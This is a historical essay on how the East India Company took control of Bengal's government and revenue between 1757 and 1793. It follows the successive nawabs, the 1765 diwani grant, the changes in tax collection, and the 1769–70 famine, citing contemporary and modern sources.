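Mir Jafar was in his own capital among his own courtiers when Clive came to see him at the end of June, but he would not take the throne until Clive placed him on it. Clive told him that the English would not interfere in his government. They would keep their army in the field as long as he needed it, then return to Calcutta and attend to trade.

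### The price of the throne

Mir Jafar had promised the Company 100 lakh rupees and the people of Calcutta another 77 lakh for their losses: 50 lakh to the English residents, 20 lakh to Hindus, Muslims and other inhabitants, and 7 lakh to the Armenians. When Clive's men examined the treasury, they found about 150 lakh.

Although Clive had won the battle, he still needed a Bengali banker, Jagat Seth, to arrange the payments and help secure a lawful title. Clive and Mir Jafar took their disagreement over payment to Jagat Seth, who decided that the new nawab should pay half of what he owed at once, two thirds of it in coin and the rest in plate, jewels and goods, and the other half in three yearly instalments. Jagat Seth also promised to use his influence at Delhi to get the emperor to recognise Mir Jafar and confirm the Company's grants.

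The Company's servants also received private gifts, which a parliamentary committee later put at about £1.25 million. Clive received £234,000 of this. He told his father in August that the public and private payments together would come to £3 million. He later defended the gifts before Parliament, arguing that a present was honourable if the prince who gave it was independent and free to do as he pleased with his money. Mir Jafar was hardly independent, since he would not sit on his throne until Clive put him there.

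The Company also received a zamindar's rights over the country south of Calcutta, later known as the Twenty-four Parganas. In his order, reproduced in Aitchison, Mir Jafar told the local landholders to submit to the Company's treatment of them, "whether good or bad". In 1759 he assigned the revenue the Company owed him for this land, about three lakh rupees a year, to Clive personally, so the Company owed rent to its own governor.

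### Mir Jafar runs out of money

Clive wrote in 1759 that 50 lakh rupees was less than a fifth of what Bengal, Bihar and Orissa yielded, which puts their annual revenue above 250 lakh. On that figure, the treaty sums alone could have taken up to 70 per cent of a year's revenue. Mir Jafar also had to pay for any gifts and his own soldiers, and he had agreed to bear the cost of English troops whenever he asked for them.

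Mir Jafar soon had to ask the English for military help. In 1758 the emperor's son, who became Emperor Shah Alam II the following year, gathered an army to conquer Bengal and Bihar. Clive marched to relieve Patna, the capital of Bihar. Shah Alam came back in 1760, the same year a Maratha force entered Bengal from the south. Mir Jafar could not pay for the English troops who protected him, and his own soldiers were demanding their pay.

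Mir Jafar also looked for someone to protect him from the English. According to Aitchison, he secretly encouraged the Dutch, who sent seven ships from Batavia, their headquarters in Java, in 1759. Clive got the frightened nawab to order the ships to leave, and used the order as his authority to attack them. The Dutch lost on land and on the river. Clive had already told William Pitt, the minister directing Britain's war, that Mir Jafar would probably stay loyal "while he has no other support".

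Holwell, who was acting governor after Clive went home in 1760, blamed the nawab, Mir Jafar. In a memorial for the next governor, Henry Vansittart, he wrote that the Company had to extort every payment from Mir Jafar, and accused him of murdering ministers who were friendly to the English. Holwell was arguing for a change of ruler, so he had reason to make Mir Jafar look as bad as possible. Muir accepts that Mir Jafar governed poorly but doubts that any nawab could have done well. The Company's servants were damaging the trade that the nawab taxed, and he had to pay for the presents they demanded as well as the army.

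Lightning killed Miran that summer. Vansittart and his colleagues chose Mir Qasim, Mir Jafar's son-in-law, and made a treaty with him at Calcutta in September. Under its terms, Mir Jafar would keep his titles and Mir Qasim would become his deputy and heir. In October Vansittart went to Murshidabad with troops. Mir Jafar preferred to retire to Calcutta, and Mir Qasim became nawab.

The debts to the Company's army had been the main problem, so the new treaty gave the Company the revenue of three large districts, Burdwan, Midnapur and Chittagong, to pay for the troops. Mir Qasim also took on Mir Jafar's outstanding debts and, according to Banglapedia's *Mir Qasim*, paid £200,000 in cash to the Calcutta council. The Company now had a regular income for its army, but the nawab had to meet the old debts with three fewer districts to tax.

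### Mir Qasim tries to govern

Mir Qasim thought that he had bought the throne and that the English should now leave him to rule. He was abler than his father-in-law. He moved his capital from Murshidabad to Monghyr, farther up the Ganges in Bihar and well away from Calcutta. Bangladesh Post's *Mir Qasim made Nawab of Bengal* (2024) dates the move to 1762, after the Company had ignored his repeated complaints about its agents. At Monghyr he built up an army with European-style infantry and artillery. Its commander was Gurgin Khan, an Armenian whose brother, Khwaja Petrus, had carried Mir Jafar's offer in 1757.

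Mir Qasim had less success with the Company's servants. He complained to Vansittart in March 1762 that their agents were behaving as tax collectors and landholders in every district, under the Company's flag, and would not let his officers do their work. William Ellis, the head of the English post at Patna, sent a company of sepoys to search the fort at Monghyr for deserters, but Mir Qasim refused to let them in.

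Warren Hastings, an English servant of the Company who later became governor-general, confirmed much of this when he travelled up the Ganges that April. He wrote that he had hardly passed a boat without an English flag, and that people deserted small towns and shut their shops when they saw his party coming, because they expected soldiers to rob them. He thought the abuses would continue until someone fixed a clear boundary between the nawab's authority and the Company's privileges.

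Governor Vansittart agreed with Mir Qasim that English private traders would pay a duty of 9 per cent on goods they carried within the country, while Indian merchants went on paying far more. These terms favoured the English, but the Calcutta council, most of whose members traded privately themselves, rejected them. The council would accept a duty of only 2½ per cent, and only on salt. Vansittart had just one vote on the council and could not overrule it.

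In 1763 Mir Qasim abolished the duties for everyone for two years. This cost him the customs revenue, but it also made the dastak worthless, because an Indian merchant could now send salt to Patna on the same terms as an English one. The council demanded that the nawab tax his own subjects again, and only Vansittart and Hastings objected.

Mir Qasim seems to have had no other option left, since he had already tried complaints and then a compromise with the governor. Exempting all traders from duties did not infringe the Company's rights under the farman, because its goods still travelled free. But the men who commanded the Company's army depended on an unequal tax for their private fortunes, and they would not accept a ruler who removed it.

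### War and the battle of Buxar

Ellis began the fighting in June 1763, when he seized the city of Patna with about 300 Europeans and 2,500 sepoys. Mir Qasim's troops recaptured it and took Ellis prisoner. Muir suspects that Ellis had wanted a war to clear the way for his and his friends' trade.

The council brought Mir Jafar back in July and sent an army north under Major Thomas Adams. Mir Qasim's new troops fought much harder than the army at Plassey had, and the battle near Katwa in July was among the bloodiest of the war. But Adams won there, again at Giria in August, and then at Udhua Nala in September, where he stormed a strong position between the river and the hills. Mir Qasim had his English prisoners killed at Patna, which ended any chance that Vansittart might defend him. He also killed the two heads of the Jagat Seth house, whom he suspected of favouring the English. Six years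 earlier, they had helped to bring down another nawab to protect their fortune.

Mir Qasim escaped to Awadh, the large province west of Bihar. Its ruler, Shuja ud-Daula, was also vizier, or chief minister, to Emperor Shah Alam II. He invaded Bihar in 1764 with the emperor in his camp. That October, Hector Munro and about 7,000 men, most of them sepoys, defeated their much larger army at Buxar.

Buxar is better evidence of the Company's military strength than Plassey, because no enemy commander stood aside as Mir Jafar had in the earlier battle. The Company beat the most powerful ruler in northern India in open battle, and the emperor, whose authority made every nawab's title lawful, came over to the English camp. Mir Qasim never recovered his throne and died poor at Delhi in 1777.

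### The terms of 1763 and 1765

Mir Jafar's second treaty shows how far his position had weakened since 1757. He confirmed the Company's hold on the three districts and promised it 30 lakh rupees for the cost of the war. He also promised to repay any losses that private English traders could prove to the council, so the claimants' colleagues, and sometimes the claimants themselves, would judge the claims. He cancelled Mir Qasim's exemption and restored the duties on Indian merchants. The English would pay only 2½ per cent on salt. He could keep no more than 12,000 cavalry and 12,000 infantry without the council's consent.

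Mir Jafar did win one concession in July 1763, when the council agreed that he could call for English troops without paying for them. But in September 1764 he signed a note promising five lakh rupees a month towards the war with Awadh for as long as it lasted. A year of these payments would have taken nearly a quarter of the revenue of all three provinces, based on Clive's figure, and he no longer had all of that revenue.

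Mir Jafar died in January 1765, with the note still outstanding. His son Najm ud-Daula needed the council's approval to succeed him. The council made him hand over the defence of the country and keep only the troops he needed for ceremony and tax collection. He also had to appoint a deputy, Muhammad Reza Khan, to manage all his business, and could not dismiss him without the council's agreement. Members of the council also took presents from the new nawab.

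| Year | Nawab who lost office | Nawab installed | Promised to the Company | Promised or given to individuals | Districts and powers ceded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1757 | Siraj ud-Daulah | Mir Jafar | 100 lakh rupees | 77 lakh rupees to residents of Calcutta; about £1.25 million in gifts to Company servants | Zamindar's rights south of Calcutta; exclusion of the French |
| 1760 | Mir Jafar | Mir Qasim | Payment of Mir Jafar's debts | £200,000 to the Calcutta council | Revenue of Burdwan, Midnapur and Chittagong |
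| 1763 | Mir Qasim | Mir Jafar | 30 lakh rupees; from 1764, 5 lakh a month during the war | Compensation for private traders' losses | The three districts confirmed; a limit on the nawab's army; duties restored on Indian merchants |
| 1765 | None (Mir Jafar died in office) | Najm ud-Daula | 5 lakh rupees a month continued during the war | The rest of the traders' compensation; presents to councillors | Defence of the province; a veto over the dismissal of the nawab's deputy and a say in choosing his revenue officials |

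### Palace revolution or conquest?

Some historians see Plassey as a Bengali palace revolution in which the plotters hired a foreign army. A general had already overthrown a nawab with help from rich men in 1740, when Alivardi Khan took the throne by force. An essay on the military history site Weapons and Warfare argues that the plot began without the Company and would have gone ahead without it. Muir goes further, saying that the traders never planned or wanted an empire.

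The committee's letter of July 1757 supports the first part of this claim, since Mir Jafar made the offer. The letter is weaker evidence that he would have acted alone. Drake and Becher had broken a treaty less than five months old and had to justify themselves to London, and saying that the nawab was about to fall anyway helped their case. Mir Jafar's conduct suggests that he would not have acted alone. He commanded a large part of the army at Plassey, and even with Clive's army on the field he waited to see who won.

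Other historians call it a conquest. In *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*, Srivastava also rejects the old view that the Company became sovereign by accident and unwillingly. The essay in Weapons and Warfare concedes that the English would have marched on Chandernagore and Plassey without the plot. In the letter reporting the victory, the committee also asked London for 2,000 European soldiers to protect what the treaty had given the Company. In January 1759 Clive told Pitt that with about that number the Company could "take the sovereignty upon themselves" if Mir Jafar or his son gave trouble. He wondered only whether the task was too large for a trading company.

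"Palace revolution" is the better description of the spring of 1757, when Indian plotters chose the candidate and invited the English in, but it does not fit what came later. The Company's governor arranged the change of nawab in 1760, and its council fought a war in 1763 to restore the nawab it had removed as a failure. By 1765 the council was choosing the nawab's chief minister.

The plotters of 1757 seem to have expected the English to take their money and go back to trading, as Clive had said they would. But a nawab who owed them money and depended on their troops could not make them leave, and Bengal's politicians found nobody else who could. The French had lost Chandernagore, the Dutch failed in 1759, and the emperor and his vizier failed at Buxar. When Clive returned to Bengal in 1765, he wrote that the English must now "become the Nabobs ourselves in Fact, if not in Name".

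## The diwani grant and the takeover of tax collection

In August 1765, at Allahabad, Emperor Shah Alam II made the Company his diwan, or treasurer, for Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. The Company now had the right to collect taxes there, but very few of its servants knew how. It left the work to Indian deputies for seven years, and did not finish removing Indians from the senior posts until the early 1790s.

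### The documents of August 1765

Clive received the grant in person. The emperor had so little of his court with him that a covered English dining table served as his throne.

In the farman of 12 August, Shah Alam gave the Company the diwani as a free gift "from generation to generation, for ever and ever". He ordered all future ministers to treat the Company as safe from dismissal, giving up the emperors' usual means of controlling a treasurer.

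In return, the Company had to guarantee the emperor 26 lakh rupees a year and pay the expenses of the nizamat, the nawab's side of the government. It could keep whatever was left, because it had to maintain a large army to protect the provinces. In a second farman the emperor confirmed the Company's rights in Burdwan, Midnapur, Chittagong and the Twenty-four Parganas on the same permanent terms.

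Formally, the nawab owed the 26 lakh and the Company only guaranteed the payment. An agreement with the emperor followed on 19 August, which The National Archives catalogue lists beside the farmans. The Company's post at Patna would pay the money in monthly instalments, with a deduction if an enemy invaded Bengal. Another two lakh a year would go to Najaf Khan, a commander who had joined the English in the war.

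The nawab, Najm ud-Daula, made a separate agreement with the Company to accept about 53.9 lakh rupees a year, with 17.8 lakh for his household and up to 36.1 lakh for the horsemen, foot soldiers and attendants that his dignity required. His deputy, Muhammad Reza Khan, whom the Calcutta council had made him appoint, would spend the larger sum for him. The nawab kept policing and criminal justice in name, but he had already handed over the defence of the country in February.

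On 16 August Clive signed a different document, now usually called the Treaty of Allahabad, which made peace with Shuja ud-Daula, the ruler of Awadh. None of the eleven articles in eCampusOntario's *Treaty Text* grants the diwani, though people often cite the treaty as its source. The emperor was not a party to the treaty, but the British Library's *Treaty of Allahabad* describes a copy that he approved with a seal at the head. Shuja ud-Daula recovered most of his country, agreed to pay the Company 50 lakh rupees within thirteen months, and let it trade duty-free. The emperor received the district of Kora and part of the province of Allahabad.

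Clive also returned the country around Banaras to Awadh, although the emperor had recently granted it to the Company. He did this four days after the date of the diwani grant, which was supposed to be permanent.

### Why the emperor gave the office and Clive wanted it

Shah Alam gave away very little that he actually held. As *Micro-history Lost in a Global Narrative?* points out, he controlled none of the three provinces. Bengal and Bihar had been independent in practice since the 1740s, and the Marathas occupied Orissa. For a defeated emperor with no capital, a guaranteed income, some land and English troops to guard him at Allahabad were a good return for signing the grant. He also came to depend on the Company for his money and safety.

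Clive could have claimed Bengal by right of conquest, but *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* gives a practical reason why he avoided this. The French, Dutch and other Europeans paid duties in Bengal, and they might refuse to pay them to a rival trading company that called itself nawab. With a nawab still on the throne, the Company could take the revenue without giving the other Europeans "umbrage".

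The emperor's name also mattered to Indians. Zamindars, bankers and officials held lands and titles under Mughal grants, so they could obey a Mughal diwan without admitting that foreigners had conquered them. Neighbouring princes claimed their own authority from the same emperor, which made it harder for them to call the Company a usurper. Clive had thought about the office for years. Monckton Jones's history of Warren Hastings's government of Bengal includes the Calcutta council's dispatch on an earlier offer of the diwani. Clive had declined that offer because accepting it would have alarmed Mir Jafar and he had too few troops to defend it.

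After the grant, the Company had both the revenue and the army, and the nawab had only an allowance. The grant therefore only appeared to restore the old Mughal division between treasurer and governor.

### What the revenue was worth

Clive's letters from September 1765 give enough figures for a rough budget. He put the total revenue of the three provinces at about £4 million, and told his friend Luke Scrafton that nearly 200 lakh rupees would be left after the Company had paid the emperor, the nawab and the costs of collection. The table converts pounds at the rate Clive used for the Awadh payment, 50 lakh rupees to £600,000. He did not give the cost of collection, so the table's figure is calculated from his other numbers.

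| Item | Lakh rupees a year |
|---|---|
| Total revenue | 333 |
| Payment to the emperor | −26 |
| Allowance to the nawab | −54 |
| Implied cost of collection | −53 |
| **Left for the Company** | **200** |
| Army and civil government in peacetime | −50 |
| **Surplus** | **150** |

The projected surplus of 150 lakh (£1.8 million) depended on Clive's forecast of spending. When he landed in May 1765, the army and civil government were costing 11 to 12 lakh a month, and at that rate the surplus would have been only about 62 lakh. Clive also gave inconsistent accounts of the Company's income, telling one correspondent on 29 September that it would have £2 million a year after civil and military expenses and another on 30 September that it had £2 million before those expenses.

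The Company's accounts, which the House of Commons examined in 1773, show that Clive was roughly right about the revenue but badly underestimated the spending. In 1766–67 the Company collected £3.8 million and had £2.5 million left after the fixed payments and the costs of collection. Its army and government in Bengal cost nearly £1.3 million, twice his peacetime estimate, which left a surplus of £1.25 million. By 1770–71 army and government costs had risen to £1.7 million, largely because of the army, and the surplus had fallen to £275,000.

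The Company used much of the surplus tax revenue to buy its exports. A cultivator paid silver to a zamindar, who passed a share to the Company's treasury. The Company advanced these rupees to weavers, shipped their cloth to London and sold it there. Bengal's taxes now paid for goods that the Company had once bought with silver from Europe. Clive expected to spend more than 40 lakh rupees on goods in the first year and to send another 15 lakh to China. When the directors heard of the grant, they told their employees to increase these purchases by every possible means.

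The Committee of Secrecy's *Third Report*, from the Commons inquiry of 1773, shows that the Company exported an average of about £772,000 of bullion a year to all of Asia in the five years to March 1757. In the year to March 1768 it exported none, although its sales had risen from an average of about £2.1 million to £2.7 million. But most of the fall in bullion exports came before the grant. They were already down to about £173,000 in the year to March 1759 and £27,000 in the year to March 1762, when the Company had the money that Mir Jafar and Mir Qasim had promised it. The committee could not work out exactly how much tax money went into trade, because the Company's books in India did not separately record the cash it issued for buying goods.

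The grant also meant that when Company servants traded duty-free, the Company lost the customs revenue, as the nawab had before 1765. Clive tried to buy his colleagues off with a monopoly of the salt trade. Senior civil and military servants held shares in it, and the Company took a duty of 35 per cent. By Clive's most cautious estimate, a member of council would make £7,000 a year from it, compared with an official salary of about £300. The directors refused to approve the monopoly because they blamed private trade within Bengal for the recent wars, and Clive set September 1767 as the date for it to end.

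### How the nawab and the emperor lost their payments

The Calcutta council cut the nawab's allowance within a year. Each time a nawab died, it made a new treaty with a younger brother and paid him less.

| Date | Nawab | Household, lakh rupees | Guards and attendants, lakh rupees | Total, lakh rupees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1765 | Najm ud-Daula | 17.8 | 36.1 | 53.9 |
| May 1766 | Saif ud-Daula | 17.8 | 24.1 | 41.9 |
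| March 1770 | Mubarak ud-Daula | 15.8 | 16.0 | 31.8 |
| 1772 | Mubarak ud-Daula | | | 16.0 |

All of the 1766 cut and most of the next one came out of the money for the nawab's guards and attendants. Saif ud-Daula was sixteen and could hardly bargain with a council that paid his soldiers and had chosen his deputy. In 1770 the council promised to observe its treaty with Mubarak ud-Daula for ever. The following year the directors ordered it to halve his allowance, supposedly only until he came of age, but the Company never raised it again.

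A century later the nawab's descendants asked the British government to honour the old treaties. In the reply, held in the Qatar Digital Library's *Abstract of Letters from India 1870*, Government of India officials argued that the treaties had been personal and that nobody had ever acted on the treaty of 1770. They admitted that the nawab had lost his remaining power between 1772 and 1781 because he was "too weak to resist". The officials had a reason to play down the treaties because they were defending the government against a claim for money, but their account of the nawab's weakness fits the shrinking payments.

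The emperor lost all of his share. In 1771 he left Allahabad for Delhi under the protection of the Marathas, the Company's rivals. Hastings, who became governor of Bengal in 1772, stopped paying him the 26 lakh a year and in 1773 sold Kora and Allahabad to the ruler of Awadh for 50 lakh. In eight years the Company reduced the two payments on which the grant depended from about 80 lakh a year to 16 lakh.

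But the Company kept the office and went on using the emperor's name. A lease it issued in 1779 for a market in Cooch Behar, north of Bengal, carried a seal describing the English as the diwan of Shah Alam's treasury.

### Collection under Muhammad Reza Khan, 1765 to 1769

After the grant, Reza Khan managed Bengal's revenue as deputy to the Company, which was now diwan, and governed as deputy to the nawab. He had come from Persia in Alivardi Khan's time. Banglapedia's *Reza Khan* lists him as military governor of Katwa in 1756 and of Chittagong in 1760, then as deputy governor at Dacca in 1763. Shitab Rai, who had helped negotiate at Allahabad, managed the revenue of Bihar.

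Historians call this arrangement, which lasted until 1772, the dual government. The Company took the tax money, and Indian officials governed in the nawab's name. A villager with a complaint about the courts or police had to go to these officials, who had no money or troops of their own. The Company had both, but its men could say that these matters belonged to the nawab.

Clive had not wanted Reza Khan to have so much power. On 20 May 1765 he wrote that he opposed leaving Reza Khan in his high post because Reza Khan was a Muslim, "acute, and clever". Ten days later he accused him of taking large sums from the treasury at Murshidabad. Clive tried to limit his power by having Rai Durlabh and the banker Jagat Seth share the management, but kept him as deputy because he trusted the alternative, an Indian official named Nandakumar, even less.

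Clive also had nobody to send in Reza Khan's place. The tax a district owed on paper was often very different from what its zamindar could pay. Reza Khan and his officers knew by how much, and they knew which zamindars were hiding income and which had really lost a harvest. They could read the Persian accounts and question the kanungos, hereditary registrars who kept records of land, rents and local customs.

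The Company had some experience of its own from the districts it had held since 1757 and 1760, but this was not entirely encouraging. In Burdwan, the British chief and his council had been taking nearly 80,000 rupees a year from the local raja on top of their salaries.

A single British official, the Resident at Murshidabad, supervised Reza Khan. He could see how much money reached the treasury, but he could not easily tell how much had left the villages. Reza Khan could still delay an order or dispute a demand because only his staff could check the facts. But while the treaty stopped the nawab from dismissing him without the council's consent, it did not protect him from the council.

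### British supervisors and the search for records

In August 1769 Harry Verelst, Clive's successor as governor, decided to send British supervisors into the districts. Their first job was to find out what Reza Khan's officers already knew. Verelst told them to write a history of each district and its leading families, and to record what the land produced, what the cultivators paid, how trade worked and how courts decided cases. He expected them to compare the zamindars' accounts with the kanungos' records and with what the cultivators said.

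The zamindars had good reason to mislead the supervisors, since admitting to a larger income could bring a larger tax demand. The kanungos' livelihood depended on keeping their records to themselves. Most supervisors knew little Persian or Bengali and relied on Indian clerks and agents, many of whom had business interests of their own. One contemporary critic complained that the Company had put the revenue of most districts under young men "scarcely out of their Writerships", the lowest grade of its service.

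Reza Khan objected to the supervisors but could not keep them out. In 1770, during a famine, the Company also set up British councils at Murshidabad and Patna to oversee him and Shitab Rai. The supervisors had collected some information by then, but not enough for the Company to manage the revenue without Indian officers.

### The Company takes direct charge, 1772 to 1786

In 1771 the directors decided that the Company would "stand forth as diwan" and collect the revenue openly through its own servants. They suspected Reza Khan of embezzlement and ordered his arrest. Hastings carried out both orders in the spring of 1772. He moved the treasury from Murshidabad to Calcutta, turned the supervisors into collectors, and had Reza Khan and Shitab Rai brought to Calcutta under guard.

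The Company could not prosecute even its own Indian deputy, Reza Khan, without an Indian rival who could find evidence in the accounts. It used Nandakumar, who had long been on bad terms with Reza Khan, according to Banglapedia's *Nazmuddaula*. The council acquitted Reza Khan. When three new British councillors arrived in 1774, they found him in a small, miserable house near Calcutta, according to *A State of the British Authority in Bengal*, a pamphlet against Hastings whose author had reason to stress how badly Hastings had treated Reza Khan. A majority of the council put him back in charge of the nawab's criminal courts in 1775.

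Hastings still did not know how much revenue the land could yield, and thought he might find out by holding an auction. In 1772 he and a touring committee offered the right to collect each area's revenue for five years, mostly to the highest bidder. The bids were supposed to show the land's value, so the Company would not have to work it out from the records.

An invented example shows what went wrong. A zamindar knows from long experience that his estate can pay one lakh rupees a year. The auction favors whoever overestimates this most, so he loses to a Calcutta speculator who has never seen the estate and bids 1.3 lakh. The Company records a higher revenue, but the speculator can pay only by taking the extra 30,000 rupees from the cultivators. If they run away or have nothing left, he defaults.

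Much the same happened across Bengal. Many of the winning bidders fell into arrears, and the Company had to write off part of what they owed. Some of these bidders were agents of the Company's own servants, who were not supposed to hold such contracts. Zamindars who refused to bid could lose the management of their estates and live on an allowance. But their tenants and former staff could make collection very difficult for an outsider.

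From 1773 the Company withdrew the British collectors and put Indian officers back in charge of the districts, under six British councils. In 1776 Hastings appointed a commission to find out what the land really yielded, and it sent Indian investigators to gather and copy the records of zamindars and village accountants. Their findings, known as the Amini Report, gave the Company its own revenue information, though the investigators still depended on the people whose accounts they were checking.

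In 1781 Hastings replaced the six councils with one revenue committee at Calcutta, with Ganga Govind Singh as its chief Indian officer. John Shore, one of its British members, complained in 1782 that the British understood the revenue less well than they had in 1774, and that even a hard-working committee would be a tool in the hands of its Indian diwan. Ten years after abolishing Reza Khan's revenue post, the Company still depended on an Indian official in much the same way.

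Hastings did not think more British officials would help. In a minute that appears to be his, printed in the *Appendix Minutes of Evidence Taken of The Trials of Warren Hastings*, he wrote that the diwani districts already had too many English collectors. He feared that introducing them in another territory would damage its revenue and lose the Company the loyalty of the territory's ruling family.

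### Cornwallis and the Permanent Settlement

The Company sent British collectors back to the districts in 1786. It also appointed James Grant, a British official, to bring the kanungos' records under its control. Lord Cornwallis arrived as governor-general that September. He blamed corruption among the British on low salaries, so he raised their pay and banned collectors from private trade. He also thought Indian officials were corrupt, but he responded by taking away their senior posts.

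In 1790 Cornwallis took criminal justice away from the nawab's government, moved its chief court from Murshidabad to Calcutta, and dismissed Reza Khan for the last time. British judges now presided over the main criminal courts and made the final decisions, though they still needed Muslim law officers to explain the law and Indian clerks to keep the records. By 1793 British servants of the Company held the senior posts in revenue and justice. A clerk who refused to work could delay his office only until his British superior replaced him, so no clerk could hold up the government of the province as Reza Khan once could.

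The Permanent Settlement of 1793 removed much of the Company's need for local knowledge by fixing for ever what each zamindar owed. Cornwallis also recognised the zamindars as owners of their estates. They generally had to pay about ten elevenths of the rent they expected to receive, and the total for Bengal, Bihar and Orissa was about 268 lakh rupees. A zamindar who increased his rents or brought waste land under cultivation could keep all the gain. If he failed to pay on time, the Company could sell enough of his estate to cover the debt.

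Under these rules, a collector only had to know the fixed sum, its due date and which land to sell if it went unpaid. He no longer needed to find out each year what the villages could afford. The Company abolished the kanungos' office because it thought it could now do without their registers.

Shore had argued against making the settlement permanent so soon. He thought the Company knew too little about the land and the rights of the cultivators, and wanted to try the new terms for ten years first. Cornwallis replied that the Company had been inquiring for more than twenty years, and that zamindars would not improve land while they expected the tax demand to rise. Shore was probably right that the Company knew too little. Some estates could not meet the demand, and over the next fifteen years or so the Company sold land taxed for roughly two fifths of the revenue. Many of the buyers were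 other zamindars, estate managers and Indian employees of the Company's courts and revenue offices, who knew which estates were worth having.

A zamindar could reject the terms and take an allowance, but the Company could then give his estate to someone else. Cultivators could still desert their fields, which hurt a zamindar who had promised a fixed sum. The Company gave up the right to raise the land tax, even if the estates became much more valuable. It still needed zamindars to collect the tax, but it could now replace any one of them by selling his land.

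### Was the grant the turning point?

Histories of British India often treat the grant of 12 August 1765 as the moment the Company became a ruler. *Micro-history Lost in a Global Narrative?* objects that this story of a rising empire hides what the grant meant at the time, when the emperor was giving away provinces he did not control. The encyclopaedia entry *Bengal, acquisition of* dates the start of the Company's change from trader to political power to 1746, when it and its French rival began to back different princes in southern India. On that account, the grant confirmed a change already under way, which Hastings completed in 1773.

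The revenue evidence supports dating the Company's takeover before 1765. One contemporary English writer estimated that the Company was already taking half of the nawab's revenue under the treaties of 1760 to 1764. By February 1765 it also controlled the army. The administrative evidence better supports a later date, since Indian deputies managed the revenue until 1772 and Shore was still complaining ten years later about the Company's dependence on its Indian diwan.

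The diwani grant did change what the Company could claim. Earlier nawabs had given it fixed sums and particular districts, and a new nawab could hope to bargain over them. After August 1765 the Company was entitled to all the revenue left over after payments such as the nawab's allowance, so it could keep whatever it cut from that allowance. The Company's land law also used the date of the diwani grant as a cutoff. Under rules it began to issue in 1788, people who held tax-free land by a Mughal emperor's grant could keep it if the emperor had made the grant before 12 August 1765 and they had actually taken possession.

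## Famine and coercion under a ruler that needed its subjects

After 1765 the Company depended on Bengal's cultivators for taxes and its weavers for cloth, so it had a financial reason to keep both alive and working. Yet it went on collecting most of its land tax during a famine in 1769 and 1770 that killed at least a million people, and its agents forced weavers to sell for less than other buyers would have paid.

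### The rains fail

Bengal had three harvests a year: a small crop of pulses in spring, rice in September, and the main rice crop in December. Part of the 1768 crop failed, and food was already expensive in early 1769. The rains then stopped in September 1769, too early for the December rice, and the following spring's crop was also poor.

Hunter, a British official whose *Annals of Rural Bengal* (1868) draws on the Company's letters, shows how slowly the Calcutta council responded. In September 1769 the council was still promising rice to Madras. In November it warned the directors of a possible famine, in a letter that Governor Verelst, who left office a month later, did not sign. In February 1770 his successor, John Cartier, told London that the council had "not yet found any failure in the revenue". By May the council was reporting that more than a third of the people of Purnea, in the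 north, had died.

Cultivators sold their cattle and tools, ate their seed grain and sold their children. Smallpox spread through Murshidabad and killed the young nawab, Saif ud-Daula. Good rains brought a large harvest in September 1770, but disease kept killing weakened people until the end of the year.

### Who received rice

The Company provided for its soldiers first. In October 1769 the council ordered 120,000 maunds of rice for the army, to last six months. A maund was about 80 pounds, so this would have given about 53,000 people a pound a day, roughly the ration that the Company's Resident at Murshidabad later proposed for the poor. Two thirds was to come from Patna, where fifty people a day were dying in the streets by January, and the rest from Purnea and neighbouring Dinajpur.

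The council also planned to sell rice at about 40 per cent below the market price to the 8,000 labourers building its new fort at Calcutta. It expected them to need 49,000 maunds over eight months.

Other people received very little. The Company first set aside £4,000 to relieve perhaps thirty million people for six months. By Hunter's most generous count it eventually spent £9,000, and Indian notables gave another £4,700. Sales of imported rice made a profit of £6,759, which reduced the net cost of relief to about £7,000. In Rangpur, a northern district of some 400,000 people, the British supervisor handed out five rupees' worth of rice a day.

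Some of the Company's men made money from the shortage. The Resident at Murshidabad reported in February 1770 that Europeans and their Indian agents were buying up grain before it reached the market. Others accused the agents of stopping grain boats and forcing cultivators to sell the seed for their next crop. The directors suspected "persons of some rank" in their own service and repeatedly demanded names, but never got a proper investigation. The only high official to stand trial was Muhammad Reza Khan, who had helped expose the English traders.

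That September, an officer wrote from Calcutta that balls and concerts were continuing while people lay dead and dying under the windows. CDSS, a dance and song society, lists the letter in its index of old newspapers.

### What the Company collected

The table gives net receipts from the districts the Company managed through Murshidabad. It excludes Bihar and the districts the Company acquired before 1765. The figures for the last three years come from a letter Warren Hastings and his council sent to London in November 1772.

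| Revenue year | Net receipts, lakh rupees | Change from 1768–69 |
|---|---|---|
| 1768–69 | 152.5 | |
| 1769–70 | 131.5 | −14% |
| 1770–71 | 140.1 | −8% |
| 1771–72 | 153.3 | +0.5% |

Hunter calculates that the Company waived less than 5 per cent of the land tax for 1769–70. In April 1770, on Reza Khan's advice, the council raised the demand for the following year by about 10 per cent. This restored it to what the Company had collected before the drought, although far fewer people were left to pay it. Collectors fell about 8 per cent short of the new target, but in Bihar receipts rose by 4.3 lakh rupees in 1770–71.

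Hastings admitted that officials had "violently kept up" the revenue. They relied heavily on a customary charge called *najay*, which made the surviving inhabitants of a village pay the taxes of neighbours who had died or fled. Suppose a village of 90 households owes 900 rupees, or 10 rupees each. If 30 households die out, the other 60 owe 15 rupees each. If the higher charge drives away another 15 households, the remaining 45 owe 20 rupees each. The worst-hit villages therefore faced the steepest increases. Local collectors decided how much a village had lost, so they could add demands of their own.

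According to Hastings, the government had never authorised the charge, and people hardly noticed it in normal years. He thought the survivors had paid it out of their savings and now had none left.

### How many people died

Nobody had counted Bengal's population before the famine. The estimates below start from different districts and make different assumptions about people who had disappeared.

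| Who made the estimate | Deaths | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Calcutta council, May 1770 | More than a third of Purnea | Reports from one badly affected district |
| Company officials, June 1770 | Six in every sixteen inhabitants | Returns made during the famine |
| Hastings and his council, 1772 | At least a third of Bengal | Inquiries during a tour of the province |
| Hunter, 1868 | Ten million | The official proportion, with population estimates made twenty years after the famine |
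| Rajat Datta, a modern economic historian | 1.2 million, or 4 to 5 per cent | A study of Bengal's rural economy that uses the Company's district records |

Ten million is still a common estimate of the deaths. Borah's *The Total History of the Bengal Famine of 1769-70* gives about that number, and the Environment & Society Portal gives it as an upper figure. But the estimate assumes that about a third of the people died across the whole province. In its letter of May 1770, the council gave that proportion for Purnea and said only that the misery elsewhere was equal. Hunter himself notes that no complaints came from south-eastern Bengal during the famine.

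The officials also had trouble telling the dead from those who had left. Cultivators in Burdwan were deserting their villages in large groups by November 1769, and the council later wrote of "mortality and desertion". The demographer Tim Dyson, who gives no figure of his own, calls ten million deaths barely credible because the annual death rate would have had to rise by at least 500 per cent.

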